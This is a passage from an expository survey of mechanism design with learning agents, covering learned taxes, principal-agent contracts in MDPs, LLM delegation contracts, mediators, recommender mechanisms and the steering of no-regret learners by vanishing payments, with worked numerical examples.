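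With two governments, the new method produced 5% lower income inequality and 4.1% higher output than a standard algorithm in which all the agents learned independently. But two other standard algorithms produced almost the same output as the new method. With five governments, the new method produced the lowest inequality and the highest household consumption of the four methods, but also the lowest output. These are simulation results, and Guo and colleagues don't prove that their method converges.

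### A proof for independent agents

There is a convergence proof for a narrower problem. In September 2026, Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed a designer (the "leader") that offers agents payments for particular actions in particular states. Their algorithm adjusts the payments $x$ and a guess at the agents' policies together, subject to the constraint

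$$\sum_i V_i(\pi_i;x_i)\;\ge\;\sum_i V_i^*(x_i).$$

The right-hand side is the most the agents could earn under these payments, so the constraint holds only if every policy in the guess is a best response. The algorithm needs the agents' best responses at every step, but unlike standard methods, it doesn't have to invert a large matrix of second derivatives. Wei and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where the gradients no longer indicate any improvement that respects the constraint.

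Such a point may be far from the best. In their small example, one agent will change its behaviour for a payment of 1 and another for a payment of 2. The designer gains 5 if one of them changes and 6 if both do.

| Payment to first agent | Payment to second agent | Designer's gain after payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |

All four rows are stationary points, because a slightly higher payment only costs more and a slightly lower one either loses an agent or isn't possible. In a larger test with two simulated robots, the designer's final score was 0.07, 1.75 or 8.94, depending on the algorithm's starting policies.

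The proof also assumes that an indifferent agent does what the designer prefers. This is harmless in the example, since a payment of 1.01 would remove the indifference. The assumption that no agent affects another's states or rewards is a more serious limitation, because it excludes the well, the London roads and any economy with trade.

### One rule, several outcomes

When agents do affect one another, the same rule can lead to different equilibria. Suppose two agents each choose between an old machine and a new one. The old machine is worth 3 to its user. The new one is worth 4 to each agent if both use it, and nothing to an agent who uses it alone.

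| | Second uses new | Second uses old |
|---|---|---|
| **First uses new** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First uses old** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both use the same machine, neither gains by switching, but the total is 8 with the new machine and 6 with the old one. The score of the "no subsidy" rule therefore depends on which machine they both end up using.

The behaviour that learners settle on depends on how they start. If both begin by choosing at random, the new machine earns 2 on average and the old one 3, so they learn to use the old one. A subsidy of 1.5 for using the new machine raises its average to 3.5. The simulated agents now learn to use it, and the designer records a total of 8. But real agents may already be in the habit of using the old machine. The first to switch would get only 1.5 instead of 3, so both would keep using the old one, for a total of 6.

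Restricting the analysis to potential games doesn't solve this. The machine game is a potential game, and without a subsidy its potential $\Phi$ is highest when both agents use the old machine, so learners that maximized $\Phi$ would end up at the worse equilibrium.

A designer can deal with this by scoring each rule by its worst equilibrium instead of its best. Wei and colleagues use the best and leave the worst case for future work, while a designer that trains its agents from a single starting point may measure neither. The designer can also choose a rule that removes the bad equilibrium. If it promises 3.1 to anyone who uses the new machine alone, each agent does better with the new machine whatever the other does. Both agents then use it, so the designer pays nothing. This works only if the designer can observe both choices and the agents believe the promise.

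It is less clear how often the problem arises in large simulations. Zheng and colleagues found that repeated runs in the same economy produced similar taxes, with a median distance of 0.15 between two schedules, compared with 0.57 for schedules from different economies. This is good evidence that their procedure is repeatable, but every run used the same training phases, so it doesn't show that the economy has only one equilibrium. Rawat describes a 2022 simulation by Curry and colleagues, with 100 workers, 10 firms and a government, in which one version of the economy had several quite different approximate equilibria.

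### Simulated agents and real people

The Lucas critique in economics is that past data can mislead a government about a new policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Zheng and colleagues argue that two-level learning avoids this problem, since the simulated agents adapt to every new rule. The agents do adapt, but their response is only as realistic as the goals and options the simulation gives them.

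The most direct test comes from *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the tax study. With simulated agents, the learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the baselines, including the Saez formula. With people recruited online in place of the agents, the learned taxes gave higher welfare when low incomes counted for more, but they only about matched the Saez formula on the trade-off, the measure emphasised in the simulation.

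The sharing rule of Balaguer and colleagues transferred better, but the game was much simpler. People made one choice per round and could see its result at once, while a taxpayer in Gather-Trade-Build has to plan work and trade over several years.

One response is to train the simulated agents on people's behaviour. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study that did this with a similar sharing game. The researchers recorded people playing under existing rules and trained neural networks to imitate both their choices and their votes on the rules. They then trained a designer to win the imitators' votes. New groups of people preferred its rule to several the researchers had devised.

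The recordings show how people behave under the old rules, but the designer needs to know how they will behave under the new one. A later project repeated the process, collecting fresh data under each new rule. After about seven rounds, its rule was more popular than strong alternatives designed by people.

Training a designer on participants' behaviour brings back the problem of honest reports. Tacchetti and colleagues note that participants who know about the training may change their behaviour to influence the final rule. A person who wants a larger share could refuse to contribute during data collection, so that the designer learns to offer more. The training has no equivalent of a VCG payment to discourage participants from misleading the designer.

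Voters might also reject the learned tax schedule, which included marginal rates of up to 80% on lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that governments would adopt it, and Zheng and colleagues say that their own results are not ready for use as real policy.

### Looking for profitable deviations

A high score doesn't show that every agent is doing the best it can for itself. If one agent could use a trick to take 5 coins from another, total income would stay the same, so the designer might never notice the opportunity, but somebody might find it once the rule was in use.

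Researchers can look for such tricks by fixing the rule and all the agents' policies except one, and then retraining that agent. If it earns more than before, the original behaviour was not an equilibrium. If it doesn't, the original behaviour may still not be an equilibrium, because a better learner might have found an improvement. The measured gains are therefore lower bounds, so an agent that gains 0.1 after retraining shows that a gain of at least 0.1 is possible. Rawat incorrectly describes the gains that Curry and colleagues measured in this way as upper bounds.

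The learned taxes kept their gains over the Saez formula even after the simulated agents had spent up to a billion training steps looking for ways to raise their utility and had learned to shift income between years. This is evidence that the taxes are robust, but only to actions that the simulation allowed. Agents that could also hide income, set up companies or move abroad might have found cheaper ways to avoid tax. All the agents also shared one neural network, so training on one agent's experience changed the behaviour of the others. That may make it harder for them to discover a strategy that benefits an agent only when no others use it.

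A designer can avoid relying on such searches by learning only the parts of a rule that cannot affect incentives. In the VCG payment, for example, the designer is free to choose the term $h_i$, which depends only on the other agents' reports. Tacchetti and colleagues describe neural networks that learn this term so as to return as much of the money as possible to the participants. A badly trained network may return too little, but it cannot give anyone a reason to lie. This guarantee requires the designer to go back to asking agents for reports.

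## Contracts, mediators and recommendations that agents may refuse

The simulated taxpayers could not leave their economy, but many designers cannot force agents to take part. A firm hiring a contractor or a company running a navigation app can only make an offer, which the other side can refuse.

The offer can take several forms. A contract promises payments that depend on results and lets the agent choose its own actions. A mediator acts for agents that agree to let it. A recommender only suggests actions.

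### Paying for results when effort is hidden

An agent can work hard at a job or not. Effort costs the agent 1 and raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8. The designer sees only whether the job succeeded, so it offers a bonus $b$ for success. The agent makes the effort if

$$0.8b-1\ge 0.3b,$$

which means that the bonus must be at least 2. If success is worth 10 to the designer, a bonus of 2 leaves it $0.8\times(10-2)=6.4$ on average. With no bonus it would get $0.3\times 10=3$.

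The agent's expected gain is $0.8\times 2-1=0.6$. A designer that could see effort would pay 1 for it and keep 7, so the agent gains 0.6 because its effort is hidden. The designer can't recover this 0.6 by fining the agent for failure, because the usual model allows payments only from the designer to the agent, a condition called limited liability. The agent can also decline, which *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) represents as an action that costs nothing. Doing the job without effort also costs nothing here, so the agent never loses by accepting.

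Worthwhile work can also go undone when effort is hidden. Effort adds 0.5 to the chance of success, so it is worth its cost whenever success is worth more than 2. But the designer prefers to pay the bonus only if success is worth more than 3.2. If success is worth 3, the designer pays no bonus and nobody makes the effort, although it would raise the total payoff.

A small mistake can also sharply reduce the designer's income. If the designer offers 1.99 instead of 2, the agent stops trying and the designer's income falls from 6.4 to 2.4. This sudden drop is a problem for any designer that has to learn its contracts.

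### Contracts in a Markov decision process

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) places a contract of this kind in every state of an MDP. At each step, the designer sees the state and offers a contract. The agent sees the contract and takes an action that the designer can't see. The action leads to an outcome, which determines the payment and the next state. Each side maximises its own long-run total payoff.

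With more than one step, the designer can make threats. Suppose there are two jobs in a row and success in each is worth 6 to the designer. A bonus of 2 each time gives the designer 3.2 per job, or 6.4 in total. If the designer instead threatens to offer no second bonus after a failed first job, the agent would lose the 0.6 it expects from the second job by failing the first. A first bonus of 1.4 is then enough, and the designer expects 6.6 in total. But if the first job did fail, the designer would get 3.2 from the second job by offering the bonus and only 1.8 by carrying out its threat, so the agent has little reason to believe the threat.

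Ivanov and colleagues therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each side's policy is optimal from every state onward. This rules out such threats. The designer may earn less without them, but an agent's mistake during learning doesn't trigger a punishment that harms both sides.

Their algorithm alternates between the two sides:

1. Hold the designer's contracts fixed, and find the agent's best response in every state to every contract it could see there.
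2. Hold those responses fixed, and find the designer's best contract in every state.
3. Repeat until the contracts stop changing.

If the process lasts $T$ steps, the algorithm reaches the equilibrium in at most $T+1$ rounds. There is no future to consider at the last step, so the first round finds the right response and contract there. The next round does the same for the step before it, and so on back to the start. With an infinite horizon there is no last step, and the algorithm may diverge.

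When the MDP is unknown, both sides use Q-learning. The designer chooses an action $a^*$ that it wants the agent to take, and a linear program finds the cheapest contract that achieves this:

$$\min_{b\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}[b(o)\mid a^*]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[b(o)\mid a^*]+\bar Q(s,a^*)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[b(o)\mid a]+\bar Q(s,a)\ \text{ for all } a.$$

Here $b(o)$ is the payment for outcome $o$, and $\bar Q(s,a)$ is the agent's long-run value for action $a$ in state $s$, excluding the current payment. For the single job, $\bar Q$ is −1 with effort and 0 without, and the program returns a bonus of 2. The designer needs $\bar Q$ during training, so it must train with agents whose values it can inspect. Ivanov and colleagues then test the contracts on agents the designer cannot inspect.

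The designer can guard against the cliff by paying a little extra, which is called nudging. A bonus of 2.1 costs the designer only 0.08 more on average than a bonus of 2, and the agent still makes the effort if the designer has slightly underestimated the cost of that effort. In randomly generated decision trees, the learned contracts came within 1–2% of the best possible income even without nudging. The designer picked the right action in only about 90% of states, so its errors were probably in states that rarely occurred or mattered little.

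### Contracts with several agents

In the version with several agents, the designer sees everyone's actions, and each agent's payment may depend on all of them. Limited liability means the designer can reward agents but not charge them, which makes some problems expensive to solve. At the well, a charge stopped overuse, and nobody ended up paying it. With rewards alone, the designer has to pay each agent 3 for restraint, a total of 6, to raise welfare before payments by 4. The new machine from the previous section is much cheaper to promote. The designer promises 3.1 only to an agent that uses it alone, and because both agents end up using it, the designer pays nothing.

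Ivanov and colleagues give their designer a reward that weights welfare, measured before payments, ten times as heavily as the payments, so this designer would pay the 6. They also require each contract to make the recommended action a dominant strategy. Agents that learn separately may settle on a poor equilibrium, but an agent with a dominant strategy doesn't need to guess what the others will do.

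Ivanov and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect coins on a 7×7 grid for 50 steps. An agent gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so taking the other agent's coin can gain it 0.2 while depriving the other of 1. Under the learned contracts, total reward matched that of fully cooperative agents, and payments made up just over 30% of that total. New agents that learned from scratch under these contracts followed the recommendations in about 80–90% of states, with almost no loss of total reward. For comparison, the researchers also topped up rewards at a constant rate, with payments making up the same share of total reward, but this worked much less well because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others. On a smaller grid, however, the learned contracts needed a form of nudging to perform well.

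### Hiring a language model

Many applied contracts are linear, meaning the agent receives a fixed share of the result. A single share is easier to learn than a separate payment for every outcome. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025), a designer learns such shares by gradient steps while several agents also learn, and agents should reject any contract that gives them a negative expected return.

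Language-model services often charge by the token, the small unit of text that models process. A provider paid this way can gain by producing unnecessary text or secretly using a cheaper model. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) instead pays the agent a share $\alpha$ of the value of its answers. The agent privately chooses a model and a number of tokens, and accuracy rises with the number of tokens before levelling off. A larger share makes it worthwhile for the agent to buy more tokens and, at some threshold, to pay for the better model.

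In one test, the agent chose between Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. According to the fitted accuracy curves, the agent should switch to the larger model when the contract pays it a 0.367 share of the value of its work. If perfect accuracy is worth 100, the user would then keep about 45. The best contract for the smaller model pays the agent a share of only 0.14, but the user keeps less, about 37.

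Sreenivas and Larson then had the agent learn by trial and error, and it switched at 0.409. A user who trusted the theory and offered 0.37 would get the smaller model and keep only about 30. The learned thresholds were typically within 10–15% of the predicted ones, but a user who offers even slightly too little keeps much less. In a separate test, the user also learned and ended up close to the theoretical optimum. But the agent in that test had already finished learning, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when both sides learn at once.

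### Mediators that act for those who agree

A mediator can solve the problem at the well without payments. Suppose the mediator restrains both agents if both commit to it, but overuses the well on behalf of an agent that commits alone. Each cell gives the first agent's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second restrains | Second overuses | Second commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First restrains** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 | −5, 3 |
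| **First overuses** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| **First commits** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 | 0, 0 |

Committing is never worse than overusing, and it is better if the other agent commits. An agent therefore risks nothing by trying it.

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train the mediator by reinforcement learning at the same time as the agents. Each agent can take one of its usual actions or commit, which lets the mediator act on its behalf. The mediator maximises the total reward of the agents that commit. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents without a mediator cooperated less than 1% of the time. Agents with a mediator committed about 96% of the time, and when both committed, the mediator cooperated for them about 98% of the time.

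A third agent makes this harder. Suppose each of three agents can contribute 1 to a public good, and the total is doubled and shared equally. If all contribute, each gains $2-1=1$. A mediator that maximizes only its members' payoffs will have any two agents that commit to it contribute, since each of them then gains $4/3-1=1/3$. But the third agent receives $4/3$ without contributing, more than the 1 it would gain by joining.

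The mediator can remove this temptation by contributing for a pair only 75% of the time. The outsider then expects 1, the same as if it joined. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev impose two constraints to make the mediator learn this kind of policy:

- An agent that commits must expect at least as much as it would get outside.
- An agent that stays out must expect no more than it would get by committing.

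They enforce the constraints with adjustable weights, known as Lagrange multipliers. The mediator maximises

$$\sum_{j\in C} r_j+\lambda_i r_i-\sum_{j\notin C}\mu_j r_j$$

when it chooses an action for agent $i$, where $C$ is the set of agents that have committed and $r_j$ is agent $j$'s reward. The weight $\lambda_i$ rises if agent $i$ would be better off outside, and $\mu_j$ rises if outsider $j$ is doing better than it would inside. A learned value function supplies the estimates of what each agent would have got on the other side.

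The table gives average rewards, scaled so that 1 is the maximum. In the ten-round game, agents repeatedly choose whether to contribute half of what they hold, so the gains compound.

| Public good game | Agents | No mediator | Mediator without constraints | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| One round | 10 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.83 |
| One round | 25 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
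| Ten rounds, may leave after each | 3 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Ten rounds, may leave after each | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Ten rounds, commit once for all | 3 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ten rounds, commit once for all | 10 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

In the one-round game with three agents, the constrained mediator learned to contribute on behalf of a pair of agents 77% of the time, close to the ideal 75%. The constraints matter most when there are many agents or when agents can leave after every round. If agents commit to all ten rounds, the offer only has to be worthwhile over the whole game, and even the simpler mediator does well. But those agents cannot leave during the ten rounds, so part of the improvement comes from making the arrangement less voluntary.

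The constraints also protect agents from the mediator. In another game, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but the second agent can sacrifice its payoff so that the first gets 5. An unconstrained mediator chooses the sacrifice because a total of 5 exceeds 4, and the second agent learns never to commit. The best arrangement that the second agent would accept uses cooperation and sacrifice equally often, for an average total of 4.5. The constrained mediator achieved an average total of about 4.35 and chose sacrifice 40% of the time.

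These games are small, and the best joint behaviour was easy to find in each. They test whether a mediator can keep agents willing to take part, but not whether it can also solve a difficult planning problem.

### Contracts and mediators that agents write themselves

Language models can propose the terms as well as respond to them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, released in 2024 and 2025, in four social dilemmas. Each model proposed a contract or a mediator, the models voted, and they then played under the winning proposal. The contracts moved money only between the players. On a scale from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.80 with contracts, 0.70 with mediators and 0.07 with neither.

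Most of the proposals were sound. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did, as did 94% in the public good game. Contracts for a trust game were less reliable. Mediators scored lower partly because two weaker models often failed to let a mediator decide for them even when it was in their interest. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the models that earned the most, both contracts and mediators led to almost full cooperation. In theory, though, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect.

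A contract may also need interpretation. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of language models negotiate over coloured chips that they needed to cross a board. In one version, software turned the agreement into code that moved the chips. In another, a separate model reread the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered it. Such contracts could produce more cooperation than simply swapping chips. Players could also promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but without a contract, a player could accept this help and then refuse to return it.

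### Recommendations without payments

A recommender can neither pay agents nor control their actions. *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) studies a Markov game in which each agent has a private type, such as a driver's destination, that determines its rewards. The agents report their types once. The designer then recommends a complete policy to each agent and takes no further part. Each policy maps the current state and the agent's type to a single action. All the recommendations are public.

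An agent can cheat by making a false report and then disobeying the recommendation. A driver could report a false destination that leads the recommender to keep others off the fast road, and then take that road to its real destination. Guresti and colleagues therefore measure incentive compatibility by the most an agent can gain from any false report followed by any policy. They measure participation separately, by how much an agent could gain by not reporting and playing its best response to the others' policies.

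Without payments, the designer generally can't maximise welfare and remove every incentive to cheat. It balances the two by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[W(\theta)-\lambda_1\sum_i G_i^{\text{cheat}}(\theta)-\lambda_2\sum_i G_i^{\text{out}}(\theta)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ is the list of types, $W$ is the agents' total reward, and each $G_i$ is the most that agent $i$ could gain by cheating or staying out. Neural networks represent the recommendations and estimate these gains, so the designer can improve everything by gradient steps.

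If one agent stays out, the recommender gives the others policies that hurt it as much as possible. This makes participation attractive, but only in comparison with being punished. An agent that would get 2 without the recommender might accept 1.5 because staying out would leave it with 1. The others may also be unwilling to carry out the punishment because it can hurt them too. For example, drivers who jam a road to delay someone get stuck in the jam themselves. Guresti and colleagues acknowledge this second problem but argue that agents would find it hard to rewrite their policies in the middle of the game.

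The baselines were cooperative learning algorithms that maximise total reward and ignore incentives. In repeated versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt, they achieved somewhat higher welfare than the recommender, but in Chicken agents could gain several times as much by cheating. The other tests used a lane-changing game with 15 or 30 drivers and two congestion games with 10 agents. Agents generally had less to gain from cheating or staying out under the recommender than under the baselines, and in several cases welfare was higher too. Guresti and colleagues suspect that the search for profitable deviations gave the recommender more varied experience to learn from.

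### What "approximately incentive compatible" means

A mechanism is $\epsilon$-incentive compatible if no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by cheating. Guresti and colleagues average this gain over types, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 may mean that every type can gain 0.1, or that one type in ten can gain 1 and the rest nothing. Their definition is strict in another respect, because it lets the cheating agent choose its lie as if it knew the other agents' types.

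Calculating the true $\epsilon$ requires finding the best deviation among all possible policies. Guresti and colleagues checked every possibility in Chicken and Stag Hunt, but in the larger games they used neural networks to estimate how much a deviation would earn. As with the learned taxes, the gain from a deviation that an agent has actually learned and played is a lower bound on the largest possible gain. A network's estimate may be too high or too low, so it doesn't provide even a lower bound.

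The recommender is trained to lower the estimated gain from deviating, which it can do either by removing profitable deviations or by finding policies for which the network underestimates that gain. The baselines aren't trained against this estimate, so the comparison may favour the recommender. The recommender also did better in the exact results for the two small games, which is reassuring.

The Coin Game is a more direct test, because the new agents played against the contracts. Ivanov and colleagues compared what each agent earned by following its own learned policy with what it would have earned by following the recommendations. The ratio of the first to the second stayed close to 1 on average and occasionally rose slightly above it, so these learners found little to gain by deviating.

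Nudging can't fully make up for deviations that a search has missed. To choose a safe margin, the designer needs an upper limit on what an agent could gain by deviating, and the search doesn't provide one. In the hidden-effort example, suppose the agent also has a shortcut, unknown to the designer, that costs 0.2 and succeeds 60% of the time. With a bonus of 2.1, the agent expects 1.06 from the shortcut and 0.68 from full effort, so it takes the shortcut and the designer gets 4.74 instead of the expected 6.32. If the designer had known about the shortcut, its best option would have been to pay for it with a bonus of only two-thirds and keep 5.6.

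## Paying agents while they are still learning

A contract can make a good outcome an equilibrium, but agents that learn by trial and error may settle on a worse equilibrium, or take a long time to settle at all. Steering means changing payments or information during learning to move the agents' behaviour to a chosen outcome. A designer that assumes the agents are already in equilibrium only has to make sure that none of them gains by leaving it, but one that steers also has to get them there and pay for every round along the way. With real agents, it usually has only one attempt, because it can't erase what they have learned as it could in a simulation.

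### A promise that soon costs nothing

In a stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag and catching a hare. The payoffs match those of the old and new machines. A hare is always worth 3, while a stag is worth 4 to each player if both hunt it and nothing to a player who hunts alone. Both players hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both catching hares, but players who start by choosing at random learn to catch hares.

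As with the machines, the designer can promise 3.1 to anyone left hunting alone. Hunting then earns at least 3.1 whatever the other player does, so it is a dominant strategy. The new question is how much the designer has to pay while the players are still learning.

The designer pays only when exactly one player hunts. While both players choose at random, this happens in half the rounds, and the designer pays 1.55 per round on average. That average falls to about 0.06 when each player hunts 99% of the time, and to zero once both always hunt.

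The players' regret limits how much the designer pays in total. Each time a player catches a hare, it earns at least 0.1 less than it would have earned by hunting. If its regret over a million rounds is 1,000, it has caught at most 10,000 hares. Each hare costs the designer at most 3.1, so the two players cost it at most 62,000, or 0.062 per round. A promise of 3.5 would reduce the limit on the total to 14,000 for the same regret, because a player would then lose at least 0.5 each time it caught a hare.

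### When the payments can't stop

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player whose partner cooperates can gain 2 by defecting, so the designer must pay each player at least 2 in every round to keep both cooperating. If the designer paid only 1.5, a player that cooperated for a million rounds would have earned 500,000 more by defecting, and so would not be a no-regret learner.

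Cooperation raises the players' total from 2 to 6 before payments, but the payments come to at least 4 per round. If the designer subtracts its spending from this gain of 4, it can at best break even. If it also counts the payments as income for the players, the spending and the income cancel out, and the total still rises by 4. A fine of slightly over 2 for defecting, like the charge at the well, would cost nobody anything once both players cooperated. But most research on steering allows only payments from the designer to the agents.

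The two games differ because both players hunting is already an equilibrium, while mutual cooperation is not. The same holds in large populations. In *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, Widmer, Huang and He (2025) note that if the desired behaviour is not an equilibrium under the agents' own rewards, the designer has to keep paying them to maintain it.

### A general rule for no-regret learners

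The promise in the stag hunt is a special case of a rule from Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*. They call the designer a "mediator", but it doesn't act on the players' behalf. It knows the game and chooses a target equilibrium in which no player randomises. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it pays as follows:

- If everyone plays the target, each player gets a small bonus $\alpha$.
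- If someone deviates, each player that kept to the target gets $1+\alpha$.
- A player that deviates gets nothing.

The payment of 1 covers the most a player could lose by keeping to the target when others don't. The bonus breaks the tie when a player would otherwise be indifferent between the target and another action. Together they make the target action better than any other by at least $\alpha$, whatever the others do.

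The rest of the proof follows the hare calculation. A player with regret $R$ over $T$ rounds can deviate at most about $R/\alpha$ times. With $n$ players and constants ignored, the average payment to each is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{nR}{\alpha T}.$$

A larger bonus costs more in every round but shortens the period of expensive mistakes. If $R$ is of order $\sqrt T$, the best $\alpha$ is of order $T^{-1/4}$. The average payment and the share of rounds spent away from the target both shrink at least as fast as $T^{-1/4}$, so a tenfold reduction takes at most 10,000 times as many rounds. The stag hunt needs no bonus because a player who abandons a joint hunt already loses 1, so its average cost falls faster, at the rate $T^{-1/2}$.

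Although the average payment tends to zero, the total keeps growing, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough in general. For a budget of 100 times the highest payoff, they construct players that stay at a bad equilibrium in all but 10,200 rounds, however long the game lasts. Whenever the designer's offer makes that equilibrium unattractive, the players choose actions for which the designer must pay more than half the highest payoff, so the budget runs out after at most 200 such rounds. These players still count as no-regret learners because their losses stay within the $\sqrt T$ limit.

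### When the designer sees only the moves made

In a game with several moves, the designer may not see how a player would have acted in situations that never arose. Zhang and colleagues use the term full feedback for the case where the designer knows every player's whole strategy. The designer can then compensate each player for the others' deviations, which gives that player the same incentives as if everyone else followed the target. The $T^{-1/4}$ rates still hold, and no single payment has to exceed three times the highest payoff.

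When the designer sees only the path that play took (trajectory feedback), no fixed limit on single payments works in every game. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a many-player stag hunt. In the 100-player version, chance either picks one player to choose alone or, with probability 1/101, has all the players choose in turn, starting with a random player. A player choosing alone gets ½ for a hare and nothing for a stag. When the players choose in turn, each gets 1 if they all choose the stag, but as soon as one chooses a hare, the game ends and everyone gets nothing. Players can't tell whether they are choosing alone or in turn.

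Suppose everyone catches hares and the designer wants one player to switch. The designer could reward that player for choosing the stag when alone, but would have to keep paying this reward after everyone had switched. Otherwise, it can only reward the player when all the players choose in turn and this player goes first. That happens 100 times less often than choosing alone, so the reward has to exceed 50 to make up for the ½ the player loses by switching. With more players, the reward has to be even larger.

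The designer can solve this problem by letting its largest payment grow in proportion to $T^{1/8}$, where $T$ is the length of the game. The gap between actual play and the target then still shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, but the average payment shrinks more slowly, as $T^{-1/8}$.

Some equilibria require players to randomise, and in some games vanishing payments alone can't lead players to them. A designer who also recommends actions can lead players to follow any plan of recommendations that nobody gains by disobeying.

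### What information can't replace

A designer that knows something the players don't might try to steer them by choosing what to reveal, which is cheaper than paying them. Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (August 2025) showed in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* that this isn't always enough, even when combined with vanishing payments.

In their game, two players decide whether to invest, and only the designer knows whether conditions are good or bad. Suppose good and bad conditions are equally likely, and a player who invests alone gets 1. If both invest, each gets 2 in good conditions and −3 in bad ones. A player who doesn't invest gets 0. The designer wants both to invest in every round and can send public signals about the conditions.

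If the players always invest together, each gets −0.5 on average, whatever the signals. A player that never invests gets 0, so no signal can make constant investment worthwhile. The designer has to pay each player at least 0.5 per round on average, and this amount never falls.

Yorulmaz and colleagues propose a payment large enough to make investing profitable even in bad conditions, which in this example means more than 3. (The printed condition lacks a minus sign.) But the designer does best here by sending no informative signals, because it can then pay much less. Without those signals, the players respond only to averages, so slightly over 0.5 per round makes investing each player's best choice whatever the other does.

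Yorulmaz and colleagues also have the designer announce its signalling rule before the repeated game begins, which gives the players a better starting point. This speeds up convergence by a constant factor, but the designer still has to pay in every round.

### Learning the players' payoffs while steering

To promise slightly over 3 to a lone hunter, the designer has to know that a hare is worth 3. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) removes that requirement. Here the designer knows the rules of the game and its own objective but not the players' utilities, and it sees only one outcome per round.

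The principal learns the players' utilities by making test offers. Suppose it wants to know how much more a player gains from catching a hare than from hunting the stag when the other player catches hares. It pays the other player twice the highest payoff for each hare, so that player keeps catching them, and offers the first player a bonus for hunting the stag. The first player learns to hunt the stag almost always if the bonus is well above the difference, and almost never if it is well below. A bonus close to the difference leaves the player nearly indifferent, so the test may be inconclusive.

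The designer therefore tests two bonuses at each stage. At first it knows only that the difference is between 0 and 4, and it tries bonuses of 1 and 3. The true difference is 3, so the test with a bonus of 3 is inconclusive, but the test with a bonus of 1 shows that the difference is at least about 1. The two bonuses are far enough apart that at least one test is always conclusive, so the range of possible values shrinks at every stage. Halving the final error takes about four times as many rounds. The designer must also run these tests for every combination of actions by the other players. With ten players and two actions each, there are 1,024 joint actions.

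The full algorithm, Learn-Compute-Steer, does three things:

1. **Learn.** About $T^{3/4}$ of the $T$ rounds are for test offers. In a million rounds, that is about 32,000, or 3%.
2. **Compute.** After every round, the designer updates a plan of private recommendations. One procedure looks for recommendations that suit the designer, while another looks for the disobedience that would gain a player the most, given the current estimates.
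3. **Steer.** In all other rounds, the designer sends recommendations from the average plan so far. It pays a bonus of $T^{-1/8}$ to each player if everyone obeys, and $8nT^{1/8}$ to each obedient player if someone doesn't.

Yorulmaz and Başar prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, two gaps shrink as $T^{-1/4}$: the gap between what the players do and what the designer asks of them, and the designer's shortfall from the best result it could get with recommendations that nobody gains by disobeying. The average payment shrinks as $T^{-1/8}$. This settles whether a designer that sees only the path of play can find the best equilibrium and steer players to it at the same time, which Zhang and colleagues had left open.

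In 20 simulated runs of a stag hunt, the players began obeying after the first few updates, while the recommendations took longer to improve.

The payments fall so slowly that cutting them tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds. In a game of a million rounds, the bonus for obedience is about 18% of the highest payoff. Reducing it to 1.8% would take $10^{14}$ rounds, or more than 3,000 years at 1,000 rounds per second. Better analysis of the same algorithm couldn't improve this rate much, because the designer pays the bonus in almost every round once the players obey.

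The other payment creates a different risk: players could take turns disobeying to collect it. With two players and a million rounds, an obedient player gets about 90 times the highest payoff whenever the other disobeys, so players who took turns would each average about 45 times the highest payoff per round. The theorem excludes this because each player would have done slightly better by always obeying, given what the other did. But the side payments between agents that Kolumbus and colleagues studied might sustain such an arrangement.

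### A separate memory for each context

The proof also needs an unusual assumption about memory. The designer labels each round with a context, and every player must keep a separate learning state for each context. A player starts a new state when a context first appears and resumes that state whenever the context returns. Each test uses new contexts, while all steering rounds share one context per player.

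Without this separation, the tests would interfere with the steering. In the stag hunt test, the second player receives twice the highest payoff for every hare. If it kept one running total for all rounds, it would finish the tests strongly inclined to catch hares, and the designer would first have to undo this.

A program can meet the assumption by running a fresh copy of its learning algorithm for each context. But the designer can't make other people's programs do this, and a person can't forget a bonus just because the label has changed. Yorulmaz and Başar call relaxing this assumption an important direction for further work.

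### Predicting how the agents will learn

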